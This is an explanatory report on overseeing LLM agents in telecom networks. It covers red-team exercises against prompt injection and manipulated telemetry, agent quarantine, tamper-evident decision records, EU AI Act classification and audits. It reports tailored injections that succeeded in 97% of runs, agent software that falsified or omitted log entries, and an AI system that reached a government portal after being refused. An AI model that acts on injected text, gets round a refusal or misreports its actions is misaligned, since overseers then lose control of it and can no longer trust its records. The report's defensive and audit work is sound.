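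An attacker who stays within the tolerance could hide up to 21 Mbit/s at this site, enough to make the first cell's 125 look like 104. The solver should therefore add the site's tolerance to each cell's reported load. The attacker could also report the correct total but attribute some of the first cell's load to the other two. The router can't reveal this, but the core network's usage records might, since they often note the cell where a session began. The two measurements also have to be independent, because an attacker with one stolen administrator account that controls both the base station and the router can make them agree.

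When the sources disagree, the software leaves the three capacity carriers on, which uses 6 kWh, and alerts an engineer. It does not need to determine which source is false.

The satellite operator can compare the load reported for the quieter region with the traffic its gateways carry for terminals there. It has to finish the comparison before the last command at 14:07.

### Quarantining an agent

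When an agent shows signs of manipulation, such as unusual tool use or figures that fail a cross-check, the operator can quarantine it by withdrawing its right to make changes, holding its pending proposals and blocking its messages to other agents. The operator should also freeze the documents and stored notes the agent used, because a poisoned manual will still affect the agent after a restart.

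Quarantine limits further harm but does not reverse earlier changes, and other agents may have read the same manual. An attacker who knows what triggers quarantine could also use it to disable a useful agent during an outage. When the signs of manipulation are weak, the operator can therefore withdraw only the agent's right to act and still let it read and propose actions.

In 2026, TM Forum demonstrated a related approach in a project called Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks. The approach admits only approved agents, checks each action against policy and records evidence of critical actions, so that impostors stay out and a compromised agent can't easily reach other systems. TM Forum's description gives no measured results.

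### Running a defensive exercise

An operator can measure its exposure by attacking a copy of the system that is isolated from the live network. The following steps build on a protocol that the survey of network and IT agents proposes.

1. List the tools the agent may use, the rules it must follow and the outcomes that count as a successful attack.
2. Trace a harmless marker through tickets, documents, logs and messages to find every place where outside text reaches the model. List the sources of numbers separately.
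3. Prepare pairs of cases that are identical except that one contains manipulated data. The manipulated case should aim at a harmless test action.
4. Run each pair several times, first without a defence and then with each defence added.
5. Give people who know the defences a fixed amount of time to get past them.

The results should include the share of attacks that succeed, attempts to use forbidden tools, blocked attempts to bypass a gate, needless refusals, and added cost and delay. Clean cases matter as much as manipulated ones. If a defence cuts successful attacks from 40 in 100 to none but cuts completed clean tasks from 92 to 60, engineers will look for ways around it. Reviewers should take part in the tests too, since they, like the model, may accept a false diagnosis.

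The survey cites a comparison across 3,250 attack scenarios in which agents were vulnerable in different places depending on how they connected to their tools. The operator should therefore repeat the exercise whenever those connections change, not only when it replaces the model.

The fifth step is necessary because a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. If none of 100 test attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, but only for attacks drawn from the same collection. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works and keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

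Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections from public sources on the application that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of the runs. Tailored text succeeded in 97% of runs on the same application, so an operator that had tested only the standard injections would have wrongly concluded that its agent was safe. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports more broadly that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against prompt injection.

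The defences in this section have not been tested that way either. Pasquini and colleagues repeated their original attacks against the cleaned logs, and Shayoni and colleagues used a fixed set of cases. Both also tested models much weaker than the best ones of December 2026. The stronger models may resist attacks better but also face attackers with better tools.

The operator can set a firmer limit on harm by assuming that the attacker controls everything the model writes, then working out how much harm the agent's access rights would allow. With a credential for 12 named capacity carriers between 00:55 and 05:30, the energy agent could cause congestion in 12 cells for one night, but it could not switch off a coverage carrier or affect the hospital. This limit holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the attacker can't change the access rules or the list of carriers.

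## Recording each decision so that it can be reconstructed

When a change goes wrong, whether through an attack or a mistake, someone has to find out what happened. By then, newer telemetry may have overwritten the old, the engineer may have forgotten the details, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. The operator therefore needs a decision record, a stored account that links the request to the evidence, the model's output, the checks, the approval, the action and its result.

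### What the record should contain

Cui and colleagues already ask for many of the necessary fields. Their draft uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Other fields appear only in a list of what the audit record includes, or as optional entries in the data model at the end.

| Field | Question it answers | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What did the engineer ask for? | Not named |
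| Model and prompt version | Which version of the agent made the plan? | Model: MUST; prompt: described as important |
| Snapshot of the inputs | What did the agent know at the time? | MUST |
| Documents, with version and time | Did the agent use an outdated manual? | SHOULD |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent look up, and what came back? | Results: SHOULD |
| Proposal | What exactly did the agent propose? | MUST |
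| Check results | Which checks passed, failed or did not run? | Named as a need |
| Confidence | What score did the engineer see? | Optional entry |
| Reviewer | Who decided? | Optional entry |
| Decision and reason | What did the reviewer decide, and why? | Decision: listed; reason: not named |
| Executed command | What reached the network? | Listed |
| Observed effect | Did the change work? | Not named |
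| Rollback | When did service return? | Not named |

The draft is weakest on what happens after approval. An operator that stored only the draft's fields would know which command went to the network, but not whether it worked or how long customers were without service.

Plans that are never carried out need records too. A rejected plan or an expired approval produces no command, so a log of commands would not include it. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) therefore proposes recording each authorisation decision, whether or not an action follows.

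Each record should also link to the agent's own history. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model and prompt were in use and who approved them, but companies often scatter this information across build logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes a single trail that records technical versions alongside approvals and waivers. In the energy agent's records, the entry "prompt v14" should link to the name of the person who approved that prompt.

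### Reconstructing the hospital decision

Suppose, in a worse version of the running example, that nobody has put the hospital on the list of critical sites. The plan that includes its cell then needs only one approval, and it goes live. A shortened, invented record of that night might look like this:

```
record      0042, trace 7c1e
request     15:02  engineer A: save energy, do not harm service
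agent       energy agent, model version M-08, prompt v14
inputs      15:10  traffic for 7 nights, 40 cells
            15:11  site status: all sites working
documents   carrier switch-off procedure, v6, 2 March
tools       get_traffic: ok; get_site_status: ok; solver: ok
proposal    capacity carrier off in 12 cells, incl. 22 (hospital),
            01:00-05:00
checks      format, permissions, policies: passed
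            backup coverage: SKIPPED, no data on planned work,
            waiver W-7
confidence  93
review      16:58 opened; 17:00 approved by engineer B
            reason: "low traffic"
executed    01:00  12 commands, identical to approved plan
effect      02:05  cell 22 at 108% of capacity, calls failing
rollback    02:20  carriers on; 02:23 service normal
```

An investigator can work backwards from the failure. Cell 22 ran out of capacity after a major accident, while a crew had the backup site out of service. The commands match the approved plan, so nobody changed the plan between approval and execution. The traffic figures were correct. The site status was also correct at 15:11, because the crew did not start until midnight. The agent never checked the maintenance calendar, and the stored configuration for prompt v14 includes no tool for doing so.

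The backup check should have caught the problem, but it did not run because waiver W-7 allowed the operator to skip it. The waiver dates from March, when managers expected to connect the calendar within weeks, and it has no expiry date. The operator therefore has to connect the calendar, put an end date on every waiver and add the hospital to the list of critical sites. If the operator only reprimanded engineer B, the next plan could fail in the same way.

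### What the record proves and what it suggests

If the entries are genuine and complete, the record proves what data the agent received, that one check did not run, and that someone using engineer B's account approved this exact plan. It only suggests that engineer B overlooked the skipped check. The screen was open for two minutes, but the engineer might have spent that time on the phone with a colleague who wrongly said the backup site was working. The record also cannot prove that the agent would have left out the hospital if it had seen the calendar, and neither can the agent's rationale, because it may not state what determined the plan.

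How much a log entry proves depends on which system recorded it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's statement. If the log for that hour is lost, it remains unknown whether the email was approved, because the lost entries may have included an approval.

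The approval system, not the agent, should therefore write the approval entry for the carrier plan, and the entry has to list the 12 cells and the hours. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in a current draft on agent identity include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. For the carrier plan, a record with only those fields might contain "switch off a capacity carrier" but not the location.

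### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator might want to rerun the request to see whether the agent makes the same plan. It may not, for several reasons.

The first is sampling, the random selection of each next piece of text. An operator can switch it off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable piece, but the output can still vary.

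The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. If two possible next pieces of text are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and all the text that follows may differ.

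*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, measured this effect by giving an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard calculations.

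An operator can use this method only on servers it controls, and different hardware can still change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can vary with the type and number of processors, and recommends higher numerical precision to reduce this variation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a less resource-intensive way to correct for differences between precision settings, but it does not guarantee identical outputs.

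The model may also no longer be available. A dated version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, according to a list quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. After a shutdown, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for the model through its standard interface. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. An operator can use that time to rerun decisions still under investigation. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the exact version for as long as it likes.

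A replay may produce the same plan through different steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. In one set-up, the agent reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, the agent quarantined a faulty trade record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

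Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries today's systems, from a controlled replay, in which it receives saved results. The hospital investigation needs a controlled replay because the backup site is working again, so a live rerun would use the wrong data. The agent may make a query during the replay that it did not make the first time, so the test also needs a rule for queries that have no saved result.

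The operator can test whether the calendar would have helped by adding the crew's booking to the saved inputs and running a controlled replay. Suppose the agent includes cell 22 in 19 of 20 plans without the booking, in 17 of 20 when the booking gives only the street address, and in one of 20 when it gives the site's number. Connecting the calendar would then help only if the operator also matched addresses to site numbers.

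If the operator stored the full inputs, tool results and output, it can judge whether the original decision was sound without replaying it. Fingerprints of these texts are not enough. A fingerprint can confirm that a traffic report produced later is the original, but nobody can read the load of cell 22 from it. The tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores only fingerprints of its prompts and responses by default, to limit the data it holds.

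The record should also keep the model's raw output separate from the software's interpretation of it. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the software filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the output. The logs did not mark these defaults, so some of the repeated decisions may have come from the software rather than the model.

### Detecting changes to the records

After an outage, someone may be tempted to change "skipped" to "passed". A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. For each new record, the software calculates

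h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i),

so every fingerprint depends on all the records before it. If someone edits record 42, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored h(42). Replacing h(42) as well causes a mismatch at record 43, and so on to the end of the log.

A person with full control of the log can get round this by recalculating every fingerprint from record 42 onwards, which takes a computer moments. The operator therefore has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside that person's control, such as an auditor. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, suggests using a public log or storage that nobody can overwrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes fingerprints on a blockchain. If the operator hands over a fingerprint once a day, the person could still rewrite any records made since the last handover. Hourly handovers would limit this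 to the past hour's records, with almost no extra effort.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this with coding agents in *Hearsay*. In 28 runs, they made the software that runs an agent falsify its own log, leaving out the model's reply in half the runs and inventing a sentence in the rest. The hash chain verified every time. One widely used program, run as released, also left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs.

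People who read a log carefully can still miss most alterations. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs, a majority vote of three human readers caught 37% of the alterations. Comparing the log with a second one, written by separate software between the agent and the model, worked much better. In a test whose rules the researchers fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. The agents worked on short programming tasks, so the rates may differ in a telecom network.

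Zhao gives a short proof that a second record is necessary. An agent could make only approved changes one night, and on another night make the same changes plus an unapproved one that it does not log. Its log would be identical on both nights, so the log alone cannot establish that every change was approved.

A telecom operator's other systems can already supply the second record. The access system logs each credential it issues, and the base stations log changes to their settings. If the base stations log 13 switch-offs and the agent's log contains 12, someone has to explain the extra one. The ground station's log covers the commands sent to the satellite, but not what the satellite's own software did out of contact. The satellite should number its stored records so that engineers notice if any are missing when they download them.

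### Following one change across several systems

The carrier plan may pass from the energy agent to a coordinating agent, then to a vendor's controller and on to 12 base stations. An investigator can connect the logs from these systems only if they all use the same identifier for the plan. Web services already have a standard for this, called Trace Context, in which a request carries one trace number throughout and a second number that identifies the previous step.

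*NETCONF Extension to support Trace Context propagation* (Gagliano, Rennerskog and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Cisco, Deutsche Telekom and another company, adds the same trace numbers to NETCONF messages. Common monitoring tools could then collect everything about one change, from the first request to the individual device. *Configuration Tracing via trace-id* (2024), from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would have each device store the trace number with the change. The NETCONF extension is optional, and its draft advises devices not to reject a command because of a faulty trace number. An operator that wants every change to be traceable therefore has to enforce tracing in its own controller.

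A trace number also does not show who authorized an agent to act. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes also recording the agent's identity, the person or agent it acts for, and its current permissions. Each participant would write its own records, normally to a store separate from the agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common record format with a built-in hash chain. All four proposals are drafts, so an operator that buys agents now should sign contracts that require the shared identifier and give it the right to obtain records.

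Two TM Forum demonstration projects from 2026 included audit trails for telecom agents. TM Forum's *Agents that understand telecom. Trusted autonomy for production* describes one in which agents from different vendors handled network faults, business customers' complaints and new orders from start to finish without human handoffs. The system records every exchange between vendors in an unalterable log that names the agent responsible and that the operator can replay. "Replay" presumably means playing back the recorded messages, since rerunning the models might produce different ones. The project team predicts that the system will cut the time to resolve faults by up to 80% and diagnostic work by up to 90%.

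The other is the zero-trust project, which generated evidence of agents' actions as part of its demonstration, according to TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy*. The project's proposed governance documents and three new software components were still in development. Neither project's description mentions use on a live network, or a test in which someone falsified a record or tried to reconstruct a bad decision.

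### Privacy, access and storage

A complete record can contain passwords, customers' data and details of the network's weak points. The software should remove passwords and access keys before it writes the record, because removing them later would break the hash chain. A credential's name and expiry time are enough for an investigation. The energy agent needs only total traffic per cell, so its records need no customer data. An agent that handles complaints does need customer data, but its records can replace each customer's name with a code, with a separate, better protected table linking codes to names.

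Customer data must eventually be deleted, but a hash chain depends on old records staying unchanged. *aiAuthZ* therefore encrypts the sensitive content and calculates the chain from the decision and a fingerprint of that content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content and keeps the rest, so the chain can still be verified. Anyone could identify a phone number from its fingerprint by trying every possible number, so for data like this the software should add a secret random value before calculating the fingerprint and erase that value along with the content.

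Agents should be able to add records but not change or delete them. Engineers need to read the records for their own part of the network, and auditors need temporary access to a wider set. The operator should log who reads which records, since an attacker could use them to find out when a hospital's backup site will be out of service.

Storage is cheap by comparison. If agents make 300 proposals a day and each record takes 2 MB, the operator needs

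300 × 2 MB × 365 = 219,000 MB,

or about 219 GB a year. Three copies kept for five years take up about 3.3 TB, which fits on a single large disk. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the first, which would add about 610 GB a year per copy.

Fast controllers make too many decisions to record every one in full. At 2 MB each, the 576,000 decisions that a controller makes for 40 cells in one night would take up more than a terabyte. The operator can instead store the approved policy once and add a line of perhaps 100 bytes for each decision, or about 58 MB a night. It should keep full detail only for the minutes around an alarm.

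The law may set a minimum or maximum retention period. Within those limits, the operator should keep a record at least until the change is no longer in force and any investigation has ended. Waiver W-7 was eight months old when it mattered, so records of approvals and waivers have to outlast the nightly plans that depend on them.

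## Auditing the arrangement against law, standards and tests

Good decision records let an outsider check whether an operator supervises its agents as well as it claims. An auditor would normally start with the law and the industry's standards, but the law may impose few AI-specific duties on a system like the energy agent. Many of the standards are also unfinished or optional, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

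### When a network agent is "high-risk" in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which can cover public telecom networks.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

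According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines add that a system is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", which national governments designate under a separate directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one operator but not at another.

The first three rows of the table come from the European Commission's online guide *Critical Infrastructure*. The last two are an interpretation of the amended law.

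| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the building. |
| Trouble-ticket assistant | No | It improves service and operations. |
| Network optimiser or load predictor | No | It has no direct safety function. |
| The energy agent | Probably not | It saves energy, but a bad plan could block emergency calls. |
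| Agent that restores emergency calls when a site fails | Probably | It exists to reduce a risk to people. |

The energy agent is harder to classify than the Commission's short entry on optimisers suggests. The guide leaves several electricity tools out of the high-risk class because a person decides what to do with their output or because separate systems handle safety. The first reason doesn't apply to an agent that carries out its own plans. The guide also classes a traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances, and an agent that blocks emergency calls could do comparable harm. The argument for classing an agent as high-risk therefore gets stronger as the operator gives it more authority. Barring it from critical sites and coverage carriers weakens that argument.

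The boundary is not always clear, even in the Commission's examples. The Commission places software that detects anomalies in electricity grid data on either side of it, depending on whether the software supports critical functions such as shutdown or only gives an operator something to check.

A provider can also claim an exemption from high-risk classification for a system that only does preparatory work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would deny it to any system that produces a specific recommendation. A tool that finds the relevant manual might qualify, but an agent that names 12 cells in its recommendation would not. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

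The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft ended on 23 June, about two weeks before the legislators adopted the new definition. An auditor should ask for the operator's written classification of each agent and the reasons for it, and check that someone revisits the classification whenever the agent gains authority.

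### What the Act would require, and from when

The amending regulation postponed the duties for this class from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. People are likely to dispute whether putting a new language model inside an old agent is a significant design change.

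The amendment did not change the articles on logs, oversight and deployers. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, and an operator that builds its own agent is both.

| Article | Main requirements | What to look for at the energy agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | The system automatically records events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. | Records of skipped checks as well as executed commands |
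| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. | A reject button that works, and a stop that brings the carriers back |
| 26, deployers | The deployer follows the instructions, gives oversight to competent people with authority and support, monitors the system, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months. | Reviewers who can refuse a plan without asking the requester |

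Six months is a low minimum, and would not have covered waiver W-7 in the invented hospital case.

Whether or not the agent is high-risk, providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it. Training certificates would probably satisfy an inspector but would not show that reviewers catch errors, since even trained physicians did worse when given flawed suggestions from ChatGPT.

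### Telecom law applies whatever caused the outage

Operators also have duties under telecom and cybersecurity law, which make no exception for a change that software made.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires operators to take measures to manage risks to their networks. These measures must include access control, supply-chain security and procedures for checking whether they work. After a significant incident, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Each member state applies these rules through its own law.

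In the UK, the Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, requires operators to identify, reduce and prepare for risks to the availability, performance and confidentiality of their networks. They must report significant compromises to the regulator, Ofcom, as soon as reasonably practicable. Regulations from 2022 require them to keep certain monitoring data for at least 13 months. The regulations also require security tests, and the staff who would respond must not know the details in advance. These tests are a useful precedent for planting faults in an agent's work.

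The US rules concentrate on outages. Under the FCC's Part 4 rules, a mobile operator generally has to notify the regulator within 120 minutes of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes. User-minutes are the number of users multiplied by the duration in minutes, so 30,000 users without service for half an hour reach the threshold. An initial report follows within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days.

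The failure at the hospital's cell lasted 18 minutes, from 02:05 to 02:23. If 2,000 phones lost service, the total was 36,000 user-minutes, so the failure would fall below both US thresholds even though someone could have died because of it. An auditor who examines only reportable outages would miss it, so the operator needs its own, lower threshold for investigating an agent's changes. The operator also has to recognise an agent-caused outage quickly enough to meet these deadlines. An auditor can test this by timing how long staff take to trace a simulated outage to the change that caused it.

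### Standards and their status

Operators can't yet buy an agent that conforms to one agreed standard for explanation and oversight. The following summary draws on NGMN's August 2026 review and the texts themselves.

| Body | What it has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TM Forum | Autonomy levels, multi-agent designs, and guides to the security of agents | Industry guidance, which operators may adopt or ignore |
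| ETSI | An architecture for automated management, and work on using AI to make policy-driven decisions | Published specifications and white papers; the architecture does not prescribe how agents should interact |
| 3GPP | Autonomy levels and management by intent | Published specifications; 6G studies are still under way |
| ITU | Principles of trust for autonomous networks | Focus-group text, not a formal ITU recommendation |
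| IETF and its research arm, the IRTF | NETCONF, and drafts on agents' identity, communication and review | NETCONF is a standard; the drafts are work in progress |

The ITU text deals most directly with trust and explanation. *Concepts and Principles of Trust for Autonomous Networks including IMT-2020 and Beyond* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists five principles: accountability, equitability, explainability, robustness and safety. Explanations should cover how the network works in general and why it took a specific action, and people with different levels of expertise should be able to understand them.

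The text also proposes expressing trust as a percentage, preferably after an evaluation in a digital twin. A person then chooses one of six decisions, from "fully trust", which allows the system to run everywhere until the next evaluation, to "fully distrust", which sends it back to be rebuilt. But the text sets no thresholds and gives no formula for the percentage, so two auditors could examine the same network and reach opposite decisions. An auditor can use the text as a source of questions but can't certify anything against it. The document is dated 2025, but its content was frozen in November 2021, before LLM agents existed.

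The same caution applies to the Internet-Draft by Cui and colleagues. In June 2026, the IETF approved an exploratory meeting on agent communication. NGMN expects that the meeting may lead to a working group that also covers human approval.

### The gaps NGMN found

NGMN lists twelve gaps in this body of work. Some mainly concern cost or design, such as how many agents a network needs, how large systems should scale, how to control spending on models, and how non-programmers could build agents. Others are directly relevant to an audit.

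| Gap | What an auditor has to do without a standard |
|---|---|
| No detailed scheme for certifying agents, measuring their performance or widening their authority | Judge the operator by limits it wrote down beforehand |
| Little guidance on how engineers receive escalations and override agents | Test the operator's own override |
| No common framework for agents' identity and security across domains | Trace a sample of actions by hand from one vendor's system to the next |
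| No shared information models or way to exchange context | Check that two agents mean the same site by the same name |
| No telecom-ready protocol in wide use between agents | Inspect each connection between vendors separately |

The remaining two are fragmentation among the standards bodies and the lack of a vendor-neutral layer that translates alarms and settings for agents. In the appendix, NGMN also notes apparent gaps in standards for auditing and explaining agents' decisions.

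NGMN calls these gaps "potential or perceived" and acknowledges that other bodies may already have closed some of them. Its members are operators, who benefit if vendors have to support common interfaces. The gaps may still be real, but the list is better evidence of what operators want than of what is technically missing.

### Should the industry certify agents?

NGMN says a "driver's license" for AI agents is still under discussion. TM Forum already has a white paper on assessing and certifying autonomy levels, but these levels only describe how people and machines divide the work. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* reports that TM Forum and Accenture plan a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, based on a benchmark of companies' governance and trust procedures.

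Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that TM Forum has urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. Pearce summarized TM Forum's aim in November as basing trust on proof.

Certification would help small operators, which can't afford to test every vendor's agent, and a shared test would let buyers compare products. Vendors would also have a reason to fix weaknesses before a sale.

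The comparison with a driving licence fails in two ways, though. A driver remains the same person after the test, while a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. And an agent that works safely on one operator's network may lack another operator's maintenance calendar. A certificate could reasonably cover a named version of an agent, with named tools, and lapse when either changes. It can't show that an operator's reviewers are paying attention or that the operator's kill switch works. A governance certificate is even weaker evidence about a particular agent, because it covers the company's procedures.

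### An audit in five steps

The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method. The auditor should not report to whoever runs the agents, and should agree on the pass marks with the operator before seeing any results.

**The auditor reconstructs a sample of decisions.** The sample comes from the changes that the network equipment logged, because the agent's own log may omit some. The auditor might pick 60 ordinary changes at random from a year's log, then add every change to a critical site and every emergency approval. The auditor samples rejected and expired plans separately, from the approval system. For each decision, someone who was not involved tries to establish from the records alone what information the agent had, which checks ran, who approved the plan and what happened next.

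Auditors should plant a fault at each stage. Reviewers should already encounter planted errors in their daily work, but an audit has to test the other safeguards too.

| Stage | Planted fault | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Low load figures that contradict the transport router's | The carriers stay on and an engineer gets an alert. |
| Configuration checks | A switch-off that lasts four minutes | The range check rejects it. |
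| Simulation | A plan that overloads a cell after a concert | The plan fails. |
| Human review | A hospital whose backup site is under maintenance | The reviewer refuses or asks about the backup. |
| Rollout | Test readings in which dropped calls double in the first cells | The rollout stops. |
| Monitoring | A simulated failure of emergency calls | The alarm reaches someone who acts on it. |
| Records | A "skipped" check changed to "passed" in a copy of the log | The fingerprints no longer match. |

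The auditor has to insert each fault after the safeguards that come before the one being tested. If the auditor always starts with a malformed draft, the schema check will stop it, and the audit will not show whether the reviewers or the alarms work. As in the daily tests, no planted plan may reach the live network.

A test with few planted faults gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If they catch 14 of 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

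The auditor tests the kill switch and the rollback on a night with little traffic, by having the agent switch off capacity carriers in two test cells and stopping it halfway through. The access system should reject the agent's next command, the carriers should come back on and the logs should be intact. The auditor repeats the test with the agent's software frozen, to confirm that the switch works without the agent's cooperation, and records how long phones take to regain normal service. For the satellite agent, the auditor should run the test on a copy of the satellite's software on the ground and cut off contact after the change.

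The auditor needs to compare three lists: what the operator's policy allows, what the access system grants, and what the agent has used in the past 90 days. For example, the policy might allow the energy agent to switch 38 capacity carriers, while the access system grants it all 40 because an engineer added two during a test, and the agent has used 31. The two extra rights, which cover the hospital and the railway station, are a serious finding even though the agent never used them. The seven rights that the policy allows but the agent hasn't used are a reason to ask whether it needs them.

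The auditor should review refused requests separately, especially if the agent later got the same result another way. Pearce mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after the portal had denied its first request. The auditor should also send test equipment a forbidden command from the agent's account, since a rule that looks right in a file may never have been loaded onto the equipment.

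The auditor interviews the reviewers one at a time, without their managers, and shows each one a plan they approved. The auditor can usefully ask what would have made them refuse it, what information was missing, and when they last refused a plan and what happened afterwards. People misremember, so the auditor compares the answers with the records. A reviewer who describes a careful check of backup sites but approved the plan after 20 seconds may be describing the official procedure rather than what they did.

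### What 300 clean changes can show

Suppose that an agent has made 300 changes and none did any harm. If the true rate of harmful changes is p and the changes are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Here the upper bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At 300 changes a day, a rate of 1% would mean three harmful changes a day. If the auditor finds one harmful change among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

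Even 1% is often too optimistic. If the operator replaced the model after the first 200 changes, the current agent has made only 100 changes, and its bound is 3%. The earlier record is still somewhat useful if the new model behaves similarly, but the operator can't know how useful without testing the new model.

Dependence between changes can weaken the bound more. The 300 changes might be 12 carriers switched off on each of 25 nights. If one stale traffic report would spoil all 12 changes in a night, the operator has only 25 independent trials, and the bound is about 11%. Changes in a group are usually only partly dependent. A common correction divides the number of changes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how strongly its members fail together. With m = 12 and an invented r of 0.2, the 300 changes count as about 94 independent ones, and the bound is 3.2%.

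The changes also have to be comparable with those whose outcomes the operator wants to predict. If only ten of the 300 changes affected critical sites, the bound for changes at critical sites is 26%. If monitoring detects 60% of harmful changes, the 1% bound applies only to detected harm, and the bound for all harm is about 1.7%.

### A working process and a process on paper

Auditors can easily collect documents showing that a safeguard exists, but they need different evidence to determine whether it catches errors.

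| Safeguard | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it catches errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 365 signed approvals | The share of planted faults that reviewers stopped |
| Simulation | A report attached to every plan | Forecasts compared with measured loads, including on unusual nights |
| Kill switch | A written procedure | A drill that stopped the agent and restored service |
| Decision records | A retention policy | Sampled decisions that an outsider could reconstruct |

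An auditor who only read AT&T's procedures could have passed the company, although the required peer review never took place. At Optus, three reviews all missed the error, so an auditor who only counted reviews could have passed that company too.

The operator should fail the audit if any of these things happens:

- The equipment carried out a change for which the approval system has no valid approval or standing policy.
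- The agent can perform a forbidden action, whether or not it has done so.
- The kill switch fails to stop the agent, or stops it and leaves customers without service.
- A planted fault that could cut off emergency calls passes every safeguard.
- An outsider can't reconstruct a change to a critical site.
- Reviewers can't refuse a plan, or suffer for refusing one.

Other findings are matters of degree. If two of 60 ordinary records lack a document version, the operator can fix the software and carry on. If reviewers catch fewer faults than the agreed minimum, the operator should reduce their workload or move the affected kind of change to a stricter class.

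After a failure, the agent goes back to only drafting proposals for the affected kind of change until the operator has repaired the safeguard and passed a new test. The new test needs new faults, because everyone will already know the old ones.
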